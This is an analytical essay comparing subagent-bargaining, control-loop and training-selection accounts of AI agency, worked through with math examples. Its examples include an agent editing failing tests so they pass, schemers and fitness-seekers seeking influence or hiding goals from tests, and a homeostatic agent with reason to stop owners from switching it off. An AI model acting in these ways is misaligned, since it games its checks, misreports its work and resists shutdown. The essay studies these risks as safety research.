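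In the discussion of *Why Subagents?*, a commenter pointed out that the model's behaviour depends mostly on the veto, and Wentworth agreed. Replacing the veto with majority voting can make the group's preferences cyclic. Suppose three members rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a money pump can exploit this cycle. Dividing an agent into parts therefore predicts very little without a rule for how the parts decide.

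Another commenter worried that, for some sets of preferences over possible states of the world, the committee would need more members than the world has atoms. Someone replied that real preferences are much more orderly, since people mostly care about the same few features of the world that they use to predict it. This seems right for people, but nobody has counted how many members a language model would need.

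### Wentworth's change of mind

Wentworth later decided that such a committee would not stay as it is. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had persuaded him in a conversation that Soares (2023) recounts in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, present the resulting argument with another pizza, which John and David have to share. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

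| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. With the vetoes, John averages 1.5 and David 2. If both promise in advance not to use their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often. John then averages 2 and David 2.5, so both gain.

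The promise can leave one of them worse off if the two situations are not equally common. If the pair starts with anchovy three times as often as with mushroom, for example, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. If David gives up the veto with probability one third, the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom the rest of the time. David's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

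Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract of this kind is available whenever a committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Only a committee that behaves like a single utility maximiser has no such contract left to make. They acknowledge that members with different beliefs about future offers might not find terms that suit them all, and that bargaining can break down. Their argument also assumes that members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. That is odd in a person, though it could describe a system whose designers or training process did the planning.

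The argument shows that vetoing trades one at a time is wasteful, but it is weaker as a proof that the gaps in an agent's preferences must close. An agent that compared complete plans, as Thornley's can, would also accept both swaps, and it could do so without permanently ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

### Coalitions and hierarchies

*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) gives the most explicit psychological version of this account. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, assumes that an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. He also assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and that this goal bargains with the others. Finally, he assumes that outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining strength but do not dictate what the agent does.

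Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get to heaven. A believer who learns that heaven does not exist has to drop the goal or find a sensible replacement, such as avoiding torture in this life. A capable agent will face many such revisions as it learns, so it cannot freeze its goals. Ngo expects the goals it ends up with to depend heavily on its history. A crude early goal may keep a lot of influence over a much smarter agent because it gained that influence early, as childhood ambitions sometimes do in adults. An agent that pursues one simple goal at the expense of everything else is then a special case, in which the drive to systematise has overwhelming bargaining power.

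Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, focuses more on how an agent and its parts affect each other. *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) uses "superagent" to mean an agent made of other agents, as a company is made of departments and people. Game theory describes agents on the same level well, but Kulveit thinks there is no comparably good mathematics for the relation between levels. Voting theory covers only how the members affect the whole, and it combines their preferences into a decision rather than an agent. Kulveit wants a theory that treats the whole and the parts as the same kind of object, so that it could describe a company wanting its employees to be more loyal.

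Kulveit argues in an interview, AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), that cult members have lost some of their own agency to the group. A standard analysis finds no conflict between them and the cult, because they sincerely approve of what they do and so their utility functions match the cult's. Cancer is the opposite failure, in which part of the body stops cooperating with the whole. A mind can also be a dictatorship, in which one desire suppresses the rest, or an arrangement that benefits most of its desires.

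Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, supply some of the mathematics. They represent each part $i$ as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, which is high for the outcomes the part favours, and they let the part's utility for outcome $o$ be $\log P_i(o)$. They chose the logarithm because language models train on log-probabilities. The whole combines its parts by multiplication:

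$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1 and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A part benefits from membership if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own $P_i$.

Lee and colleagues proved that when there are two possible outcomes, parts that disagree can never all benefit. The combined probability lies between theirs, so at least one part's favourite outcome becomes less likely. With three or more outcomes, they can all benefit. Suppose one part gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, and another gives them 90%, 3% and 7%. With equal weights, the whole gives them about 90.8%, 4.6% and 4.6%. Both parts gain slightly because the whole concentrates on the outcome they both favour. If the whole instead averages the probabilities, which is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen part decide, the parts again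 cannot all benefit. Some sets of parts cannot all benefit under any weights.

These theorems help identify when a coalition could hold together, but they depend on an unusual measure of benefit. In the example, either part would gain far more if the whole always chose that part's favourite outcome, so some of the apparent benefit of cooperation is just a benefit of being more decisive. The theorems also don't show that a trained network contains parts of this kind.

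### A bargain between two parts

Take the software agent that has to make a failing test suite pass by evening, and suppose that it has two parts. The delivery part wants the suite to pass on time. The honesty part wants the test results to be genuine. The agent has three options, with payoffs to delivery and honesty in that order:

- edit the tests: (9,2)
- repair what it can and report the rest: (6,6)
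- leave the work for a person to review tomorrow: (2,9)

If the parts cannot agree, the agent edits the tests, changes them back, and gets little done by evening. This disagreement outcome gives each of the two parts a utility of 1.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over disagreement. Editing gives $8 \times 1 = 8$, repairing and reporting gives $5 \times 5 = 25$, and leaving the work gives $1 \times 8 = 8$. The parts could also agree on a lottery. If they edit with probability $p$ and otherwise repair and report, the product is

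$$(5+3p)(5-4p) = 25 - 5p - 12p^2,$$

which is below 25 for any $p$ above zero. Mixing (6,6) with (2,9) gives the same formula. Any other lottery leaves both parts no better off than one of these mixtures does, so (6,6) is the Nash bargain.

Now suppose the company installs a script that submits whatever the agent has finished at six o'clock. Delivery gets something even if the parts never agree, so its disagreement payoff rises to 5, while honesty's stays at 1. Delivery will no longer accept leaving the work for tomorrow, which pays it only 2. Repairing and reporting now gives a product of $1 \times 5 = 5$, and editing gives $4 \times 1 = 4$. A lottery between them gives

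$$(1+3p)(5-4p) = 5 + 11p - 12p^2.$$

The product is highest when $11 - 24p = 0$, so $p = 11/24$, and the agent now edits the tests about 46% of the time. The product is then about 7.5, and the expected payoffs are about 7.4 for delivery and 4.2 for honesty. The payoffs of the three options and the preferences of both parts are the same as before. The result changed only because delivery has less to lose if the talks fail.

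An agent that maximises a single utility function $w_D u_D + w_H u_H$, with fixed weights for delivery and honesty, would not behave like the bargaining agent. The disagreement payoffs do not appear in this sum, so the script gives the agent no reason to change its choice. With equal weights it always repairs and reports. It switches to editing if delivery's weight is more than 4/3 of honesty's. At exactly 4/3, the two options and every lottery between them tie, so the agent has no reason to pick 46%. The bargaining agent strictly prefers the lottery to either option in it, which violates the independence axiom. Ngo cites arguments by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that the results of bargaining need not obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

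Kulveit describes a similar effect in politics. Most democracies depend on their citizens' work, which gives the citizens bargaining power. A state funded by oil or diamonds needs its citizens less, so Kulveit expects it to treat them worse on average. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and still democratic. Kulveit replied that it may matter whether good institutions came before the wealth. The settlement among an AI's values might likewise depend on which of them formed first.

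### Why learned values might negotiate

This model assumes that an agent's parts will bargain with each other. The argument that they would starts from the harm that conflict does to them. Training may leave a model with several values that become active in different situations. For example, one value leads the software agent to edit a test when an error message appears, and another leads it to restore the test when it rereads the company's guidelines. Both values are served worse than they would be under a policy of repairing and reporting. An agent that can predict its own behaviour can notice this. If it can also adopt a lasting rule or modify itself, both values give it a reason to adopt a rule that ends the conflict.

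Each value would also weigh against any rule that the agent could foresee would leave that value unsatisfied. Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, relies on this point in the discussion of Soares's *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). Suppose an agent mainly wants diamonds but has picked up other values in training. If it considers adopting a utility function that would produce no diamonds, it will reject that function for that reason. Turner expects the final utility function to include gains from trade between the agent's values. For example, if the agent also wants staples, it can make diamonds from the comets best suited to diamonds and staples from the others.

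This is a plausible reason for a capable agent to stop working against itself. But the terms may not be fair to every value, and there is even less reason to expect that people will like them. For example, a settlement between a wish to deliver results and a wish to acquire computing power could be very stable and still leave out honesty.

### Enforcement

Suppose the two parts agree on the 46% lottery and the draw selects "repair and report". Delivery gets 6, but another draw would be worth about 7.4 to it, so it has a reason to demand one. Honesty has the same reason if the draw selects "edit". Unlike companies, the parts of a mind have no court to enforce their agreement.

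Ngo treats this as an open problem. An agent that has grown much smarter will be tempted to break promises that its earlier self made in ignorance, and the earlier self could not have predicted whether it would keep them. Ngo's tentative answer is self-trust, since an agent that breaks its past commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This gives the agent some reason to keep promises that require little sacrifice, but much less reason to keep one that has come to require a large one.

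Training could also enforce a settlement. An agent that repeatedly edits and restores the same file scores badly, so reinforcement learning would tend to remove the conflict even if the parts never negotiated. But the result would then depend on what the grader rewards. If it checks only whether the tests pass, the agent will end up giving little weight to honesty, however much it gave at the start. Ngo replies that advanced AI systems may come to influence their own training, for example by producing the data or by persuading people to change the process. Until they can do that, negotiation is mostly a metaphor for what training does.

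### Which parts count

Some of an agent's parts may be left out of the settlement. A commenter on Soares's essay contrasts an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight with the belief that eating ice cream is valuable in itself. Most people have only the urge, and they treat it as something to work around when they plan their lives. The commenter expects an AI that reflects on its values to end up caring mainly about the few that are tied to its planning, such as doing science or seeking power. The AI could then work around values that designers added for safety, as people do with the urge for ice cream.

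Soares thinks the result also depends heavily on how the agent resolves its conflicts. Many people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet might be able to drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed this inconsistency, they could decide to care more about distant strangers or less about people nearby. Turner agrees that some values can lose out, especially those that are active in few situations and clash with stronger ones. The commenter who gave the ice cream example would welcome a theory of which values survive reflection. Without one, the account can explain almost any outcome afterwards by saying that the winning part had more power. Another commenter suggests treating reflection as another situation to train on, so that designers could reward an agent for reaching the right conclusion through reflection.

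Kulveit sees the same difficulty in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, which tried to convince a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft had told the model to be engaging, and the journalist presumably wanted a good story and got one, so the episode may not be the plain failure of alignment that people usually call it. If developers give a system conflicting instructions and no way to resolve them, an observer can describe nearly anything it does as following one of them.

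Designers could also make use of the parts' bargaining positions. Ngo suggests that a part aligned with humans might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did. But in Lee and colleagues' theoretical model, strengthening a helpful persona, a character that the AI plays, also brings out a hostile counterpart. In that model, to a first approximation, deliberately bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than strengthening the helpful one alone.

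### How different is this from a single maximiser?

Once its parts have settled, an agent may not differ much from one with a single utility function. If the parts can use lotteries and reach a settlement that no part could improve on without making another worse off, that settlement always maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. With the original payoffs, equal weights fit the bargain. After the company installs the script, weights of 4 and 3 fit it, though the bargain then only ties for the highest weighted sum. If the parts bargained once and kept the same weights permanently, an observer would see an ordinary utility maximiser, with the usual reasons to resist shutdown or gather resources.

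The accounts differ if the parts can renegotiate. A maximiser with fixed weights ignores what would happen if its parts stopped cooperating, while a coalition may change its behaviour when the parts' prospects without an agreement change. Parts with different beliefs could also bet against each other, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, and the part that predicted events better would gain influence. Forecasting a coalition's behaviour therefore requires knowing its parts, their fallback positions and its history, but researchers can seldom determine any of these from a model today.

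### What would count against the account

The script suggests an experiment in which researchers identify two competing influences inside a model and estimate how much each favours the available actions. They would then change what happens if the model fails to decide, while keeping the results of every action the same. If the model is a coalition, its choices should shift towards the influence whose fallback improved. If its choices stayed the same over many such changes, and one set of weights predicted them all, bargaining would add nothing to the coherence account.

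Persistent self-sabotage would be a different kind of failure for the account. Suppose a capable model can detect that two of its tendencies undo each other's work, and can reliably commit itself, for example through a file of rules that it reads before each task. The account gains support if the model writes a rule that serves both tendencies and keeps to it. If it instead keeps editing and restoring the same tests, its parts are either not in equilibrium or not the kind of thing that can reach a settlement.

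If researchers need to add a new part each time a model does something unexpected, the parts only describe what the model has already done. A good set of parts would be small, would be detectable in the model's internal processing as well as in its choices, and would let researchers predict how the model would behave if they weakened one of the parts.

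## Control loops: agents as systems that correct deviations

On the control-loop account, an agent repeatedly compares how things are with how they should be and acts to reduce the difference. Having a goal means correcting deviations from a set point, the value the loop is meant to restore. The agent doesn't need to rank all possible outcomes, and its parts don't need to bargain with each other.

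### Purpose as the correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that some machines have purposes in a plain physical sense. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of a wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between a system's current state and its goal.

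Signals from the target steer a target-seeking torpedo while it moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error determines the correction. A clock, by contrast, runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition, and a gun can serve a purpose but fires just as well at random.

Feedback can also make behaviour worse. A machine that turns towards a moving light may overshoot, turn back too hard, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. These patients can sit still, but when they lift a glass of water, their hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth. Prediction helps with moving targets, as when a cat runs to where the mouse will be.

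### A room and a cooler

Suppose a room warms by 2 degrees an hour from outside, and a cooler removes 4 degrees an hour for each degree above the set point. If $x$ is the number of degrees above the set point, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2 - 4x.$$

At one degree too warm, the cooler removes 4 degrees an hour while 2 come in, so the room cools. At exactly the set point the cooler is off, so the room warms. It settles where the two rates match, at $x = 0.5$, half a degree too warm. From a starting error $x_0$ of zero or more, the error after $t$ hours is

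$$x(t) = 0.5 + (x_0 - 0.5)\,e^{-4t}.$$

If someone leaves a door open and the room gets 2.5 degrees too warm, an hour after they close it the error has fallen to about 0.54 degrees.

The last half degree remains because the cooler runs only when there is an error. A cooler that responds twice as strongly would halve that error, but a strong response is risky if the thermometer is slow. With the original cooler, the room still settles as long as readings arrive less than about 24 minutes late. With a cooler ten times as responsive, a delay of two and a half minutes is enough to keep the temperature swinging.

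This model makes predictions about cases nobody has tried. For example, a heatwave that doubles the incoming heat will leave the room one degree too warm.

An agent that wants a room to be as cold as possible gains from every further degree of cooling, so it runs its cooler at full power and has a use for a second one. A control loop that keeps the room at a set temperature has no use for a second cooler once the error is small. Some maximisers also want a particular temperature, since a utility function can peak at the set point, but such an agent would do more than the loop does. It would eliminate the last half degree of error, and it might also prepare for next year's power cuts.

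### What a loop controls

From the 1960s, William Powers used negative feedback to explain all behaviour, in what he called perceptual control theory. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* explains that Powers thought people keep a relationship or a career on course by the same kind of process that regulates body temperature. According to *The Psychologist*, he was impressed by everyday evidence such as people getting jars open even though some lids are much tighter than others. They have to vary their actions to get the same result, so they must be comparing what they perceive with what they want.

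On this theory, a system's behaviour controls what it perceives rather than the actual state of the world. The difference matters when its perception is inaccurate. For example, if you hold an ice pack against the room's thermometer, the cooler switches off and the room warms up.

The software agent with the failing test suite could go wrong in the same way. If it controls the number of failures it sees, editing the tests reduces that number just as well as repairing the code does. If the company planned to rerun the original tests, an agent that responds only to the current test report would keep editing, while one that responds to the predicted final report would stop. News of a possible cancellation would not change the agent's behaviour unless it disturbed a quantity the agent controls.

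Researchers could find which quantity an agent controls by disturbing one thing at a time. For instance, they could make the test report show that every test passes while the code is still broken. An agent that controls the report would stop work, while one that controls whether the code is correct should carry on if it can notice the fault another way.

Powers arranged loops in a hierarchy, in which the output of each level is the set point for the level below. *The Take Control Course* gives the example of someone who wants to be successful and so aims to meet deadlines, which leads them to stay late to work on a project. The lower goals change with circumstances, so a forecaster who sees an agent drop one can't conclude that its higher goals have changed.

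### Acting to make a prediction true

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes perception and action as two ways of reducing prediction error. Jan Kulveit illustrated the idea on the AXRP podcast with the example of a cup of tea. Suppose your brain predicts that you will be holding the cup in a few seconds, but your hand is empty. You can reduce the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup.

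The quantity to reduce is variational free energy. Let $o$ be what the agent observes, $s$ the hidden state of the world, $p$ the agent's model of how the two are related, and $q(s)$ its current beliefs about the state. Then

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o).$$

The first term measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those that Bayes' rule would give it, and is zero when they match. The second term is surprise, which is large when the model makes the observation improbable. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* also gives an equivalent form:

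$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(o \mid s)\big].$$

This is how far the agent has moved from its prior beliefs, minus how well its current beliefs explain what it observes. The second form is more practical because the agent can compute it without knowing the answer Bayes' rule would give.

Suppose an agent's model gives a 90% chance that the room is cool, and its thermometer is right nine times out of ten. The thermometer reads "warm". The model gave this reading a probability of 0.18, so the surprise is 1.71. If the agent keeps believing that the room is 90% likely to be cool, its free energy is 2.08. If it uses Bayes' rule to revise that belief to 50%, free energy falls to 1.71. Changing its beliefs again can't lower free energy any further, but the agent can also run the cooler until the thermometer reads "cool". The model gives that reading a probability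 of 0.82, so free energy falls to 0.20 once the agent updates its beliefs again.

The agent could also have learned from experience to expect a warm room. Active inference prevents this with a "fixed prior", an expectation that evidence does not revise and that is, in practice, a set point. Kulveit considers the name unfortunate. The standard example is a person's expectation of a normal body temperature.

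### Whether free energy rules anything out

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that if agents minimised surprise, they would shut themselves in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies that surprise is always relative to a particular model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same reply and adds that natural selection gave animals priors against states such as dehydration. A person who expects food and company would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising.

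This answers the objection, but all the predictions then come from the priors. For any behaviour, one can write a model that gives high probability to exactly the observations the behaviour brings about, so that the behaviour minimises surprise under that model. Rohin Shah's utility function, which rewards an agent for doing whatever it does, has the same defect.

Friston and his co-authors largely accept this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa et al., 2022) calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. Adding a specific model of what an agent expects gives a theory that evidence can refute. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) likewise separates the principle from active inference as a theory of how minds work, and notes recent attempts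 to test that theory against its rivals.

It is less clear how much active inference adds to older theories. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, shows that if the utility of an outcome is set to the logarithm of its prior probability, planning by active inference can become ordinary expected-utility reasoning in different notation. Distinctive predictions come from further assumptions, such as that the brain is organised in levels that pass predictions down and errors up. Gershman finds ample support for the theory that results from this assumption, but the evidence comes from brains and may not carry over to language models.

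### Reaching a target and knowing how

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or predictions. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess with another positive number while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. A satellite is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

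Flint asks which disturbances a system can absorb, a useful question for a forecaster. A robot that moves a vase can still do so if someone shifts the vase, but a change to a few cells of the robot's memory may disable it or give it a different destination. Flint's definition of an optimising system is very broad, though. It includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree, in which no separate part does the optimising.

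Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a narrower test: an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

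$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and going left with probability 0.3. If the cheese moves so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that has learned this will go left. It will also switch if the ice changes so that it usually slips.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the cooler so that it heats, the thermostat keeps sending the same signals, the room's equation becomes $dx/dt = 2 + 4x$, and the temperature diverges. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, in RL, their definition generally excludes a trained policy with fixed weights but includes the training process that produced it.

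Language models complicate this verdict. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same definition but grades systems by how they adapt. Thermostats do not adapt at all, some robotic grippers adjust their own settings after failures, and language models adapt to the conversation while their weights stay fixed. A software agent could therefore meet the definition for any change it can read about. If it knows that the company will rerun the original tests but edits them anyway, it is failing to adapt, like the thermostat.

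### Control outside the model

In a brain, the circuits that predict are closely connected with those that move muscles, store memories and process the results. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers separate these functions in most language-model agents, a split it names after Descartes's division between mind and body. The model writes text, and ordinary software around it turns the text into actions. That software also decides which tools the model may use, what it remembers, when to retry after a failure and when to stop. Kulveit similarly told AXRP that a model's output changes the world, but the model learns from the consequences slowly or not at all.

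The split lets developers read the stopping rule, log every action and withdraw a permission without retraining anything. Another advantage is that the model starts with a great deal of competence, because human text records the results of people's trial and error.

The model receives information about the state of the task only as text or other symbols. If the surrounding software omits a detail, such as how uncertain an earlier measurement was, the model cannot correct for it. Small changes in how the software words a prompt or stores a memory can also change behaviour substantially. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a model may look weak because of poor surrounding software and then improve sharply after a minor fix, which makes testing the model alone less informative.

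Correction matters especially on long tasks. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and corrects none of them has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it corrects nine out of ten, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes rises to 90%. The model or the software could make the corrections, but a loop built into the software catches only the kinds of mistake its programmers thought of.

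RL is already moving control from the surrounding software into the model. Models trained on long sequences of tool use learn when to stop, what to record and how to recover. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this will make agents more robust and harder to oversee, since fewer of the important decisions will pass through software that people can inspect. It also warns that a model under strong pressure to get results may learn to exploit gaps in the remaining checks. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether each control loop runs in the model or in the software around it. For example, if the software stops an agent after ten attempts, that limit holds however persistent the model has become, provided that the model cannot edit the code.

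### Where set points come from

The torpedo's makers gave it a target. Powers argued that living things differ from such machines because they set their own standards, and *Beyond reward prediction errors* concludes that a system which takes its reference value from outside can never be an autonomous agent. By this criterion, a language-model agent that pursues whatever goal its user typed is closer to a torpedo than to an animal. But the criterion is hard to apply to an employee, who also takes goals from outside but does so because of other goals, such as keeping the job. The test should be whether the system has its own standards that determine which instructions it follows.

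In Kulveit's plausible account of animals, evolution first built chemical control systems that keep quantities like temperature and blood sugar within limits, and later connected a general-purpose predictor to them. The predictor then learned further goals, since genes have room to specify warmth and food but not a career. For example, someone who has often been cold comes to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors, and this expectation leads them to pick one up on the way out.

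Nobody has shown that language models have anything like the first stage. Their set points could come from the prompt, the surrounding software, habits in human text, or RL. The control-loop account's biggest weakness as a forecasting tool is that it can't predict which set points training will produce unless it is combined with another account. It only describes what a system does once it has a set point.

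### Modest goals and unlimited resources

A homeostatic agent keeps several quantities within limits and stops pursuing each one when it is back in range. Such an agent looks safer than one that always wants more. It may still harm people who prevent it from getting something it is short of, but they can often predict the conflict.

The danger returns if the agent also tries to protect its set points against future disturbances. Suppose it has to keep a room within a degree of 20 for the next ten years, and there is a 16% chance that the power supply will fail. Each backup generator halves that risk. The first cuts it to 8%, the fourth to 1% and the tenth to about 0.016%, but never to zero. If the agent maximises the probability of success, and generators use up nothing else it cares about, it always has a reason to build another, even though its goal is only to keep a room at a steady temperature.

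A penalty for each generator can limit how many the agent builds. The $n$th generator lowers the risk by $0.16/2^n$, so an agent that counts each generator as equivalent to a 1.5-point increase in risk will build three. A tolerance can also set a limit, since an agent that needs the risk to be no higher than 1% will build four. But the tolerance protects people only if the agent can meet it without interfering with them. If there is a 5% chance that the owners will switch the agent off, no number of generators can bring the total risk down to 1%, and the agent has a reason to stop the owners from reaching the switch.

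Designers could avoid this by making the agent respond only to the current temperature. It would leave the switch alone, but it would also do nothing about the power supply until the room was too warm. Customers who want uninterrupted cooling will prefer an agent that plans ahead. For them, a safer design would give the agent a short planning horizon, a tolerance it can easily meet, and no responsibility for the risk that its owners turn it off.

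## Selection in training: goals that get themselves reinforced

The control-loop account cannot predict which set points a model will acquire. The selection account is meant to predict them from training, which is a feedback loop outside the model. A cognitive pattern is any recurring piece of a model's processing that influences its actions. The grader scores the result of those actions, and the training algorithm strengthens or weakens the processing that led to it. After many rounds, the most influential patterns should mostly be ones that led to high scores. A forecaster who accepts this account asks which patterns contribute most to their own reinforcement.

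### Three motives for the same behaviour

The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen works this out in the behavioral selection model, which represents training as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One path through the graph looks roughly like this:

$$\text{pattern} \to \text{action} \to \text{high score} \to \text{reinforcement} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{long-term power}$$

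A pattern has influence in deployment if it shapes the model's behaviour once people use the model for real work. It is "fit" if the actions it causes during training make this influence likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of very fit patterns, which differ in the part of the graph they aim at.

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it on the path, such as a high score.
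- Schemers want something that comes after it. They have a long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and seek influence because it would give them the power to pursue that goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims from earlier on the path, such as making tests pass or flattering the user, that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

Suppose the software agent with the failing test suite was trained on thousands of similar tasks, and the grader checked only whether the tests passed. A fitness-seeker would edit the tests to get the score. A schemer would edit them because a low score might lead the training algorithm to weaken it. A kludge would edit them because it has come to want passing tests. All three get the same score, so the scores do not favour any of them. As with the coin runner, watching more training of the same kind would not reveal the agent's motive.

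The motives lead to different behaviour after training. A fitness-seeker that wants a high score has no reason to edit the tests if it believes the company will rerun the originals. A schemer with the same belief also stops if discovery would reduce its influence. A kludge may well keep editing, because editing always worked in training. Now suppose the agent learns that the company may cancel the project. A schemer would care about this if the project gives it something useful for its long-term goal, such as access to servers. The fitness-seeker might only hurry to finish, and a kludge would probably carry on as before unless its training had included cancellations.

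Researchers therefore can't tell much about how dangerous a model is from its reward hacking until they identify the motive behind it. A more capable score-seeker would look for new ways to raise its score, including taking control of the grader. A kludge's aims fit the training tasks, so it is much less likely to carry out a competent plan of a kind it has never needed before.

### Varieties of fitness-seeker

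Redwood Research argues that anyone who finds score-seeking plausible should take other kinds of fitness-seeking just as seriously. The best-known kind wants a high total score for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a score. But training may reinforce each action according to its return, the sum of later rewards with more distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

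Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. A model could come to care, at each step, only about the return on its current action. When the grader gives a single score at the end and $\gamma = 1$, every action has the same return, so this model behaves just like one that wants a high score for the episode. It might be safer, though, because taking control of anything important would require many actions, and the model would choose each one only for that action's own return.

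A third kind of model aims to stay in use, even if that means a lower score now. Developers would find this goal harder to notice. In an "honest test", they truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A model that aims only for a high score should set its score to the maximum if it believes the offer. One that aims to stay in use may hold back, since developers could decide not to deploy a model that misbehaves. If developers respond to a failed test by training against the failure, they may therefore replace the goal of a high score with the goal of staying in use, which the test can miss.

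Redwood Research suggests that training may favour widely applicable patterns because it reinforces them in more situations. This would favour both fitness-seekers and schemers, since each has one goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also has to work out that a high score serves its long-term goal. That extra reasoning never changes what it does in training, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. This is a reasonable but weak guess, because reasoning that takes little effort could persist even if it is useless.

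Developers can also change which motives training favours. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable on a particular task. A model that wants to follow instructions can then score about as well on that task as one that wants a high score.

### How fast a pattern spreads

Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which a model uses reward-seeking reasoning, such as predicting what the grader will check. Let $S$ be the average score of those attempts and $D$ the average score of direct attempts, which go straight to the task. The overall average is $pS + (1-p)D$.

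Suppose that each training step changes the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. With a small step size $\varepsilon$, the change in $p$ is

$$\varepsilon\,p\,\big[S - pS - (1-p)D\big] = \varepsilon\,p(1-p)(S-D).$$

If each step counts as $\varepsilon$ units of time, this becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(S-D).$$

Biologists know this as the replicator equation. Change is slow when nearly all attempts are of one kind, because selection has few alternatives to work with, and fastest when the two kinds are equally common. While the scores stay fixed, the solution is

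$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + (S-D)\,t,$$

where $p_0$ is the starting share. Suppose reward-seeking attempts score 0.1 higher on average and make up 1% of attempts at first. Their share reaches 50% when $t = \ln(99)/0.1$, or about 46, and 99% at about 92. A pattern that seemed negligible early in training can therefore take over quite suddenly. If it starts at one attempt in 10,000, reaching 50% takes only twice as long as it does from 1%.

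### Traits that nobody rewarded

A pattern can spread without causing high scores, as long as it tends to occur alongside whatever does cause them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. They derived a more general equation for it, which biologists know as the Price equation. For a trait that each attempt either has or lacks, and that training cannot alter within a given attempt, the change in one step is

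$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,(\bar\omega_{\text{with}} - \bar\omega_{\text{without}}),$$

where $\omega$ is the factor by which the step multiplies an attempt's probability, and the bars denote averages over attempts with and without the trait. This equation holds exactly for any training algorithm that only makes existing kinds of attempt more or less likely. It describes a change without predicting it, however, because someone has to measure or derive $\omega$ first.

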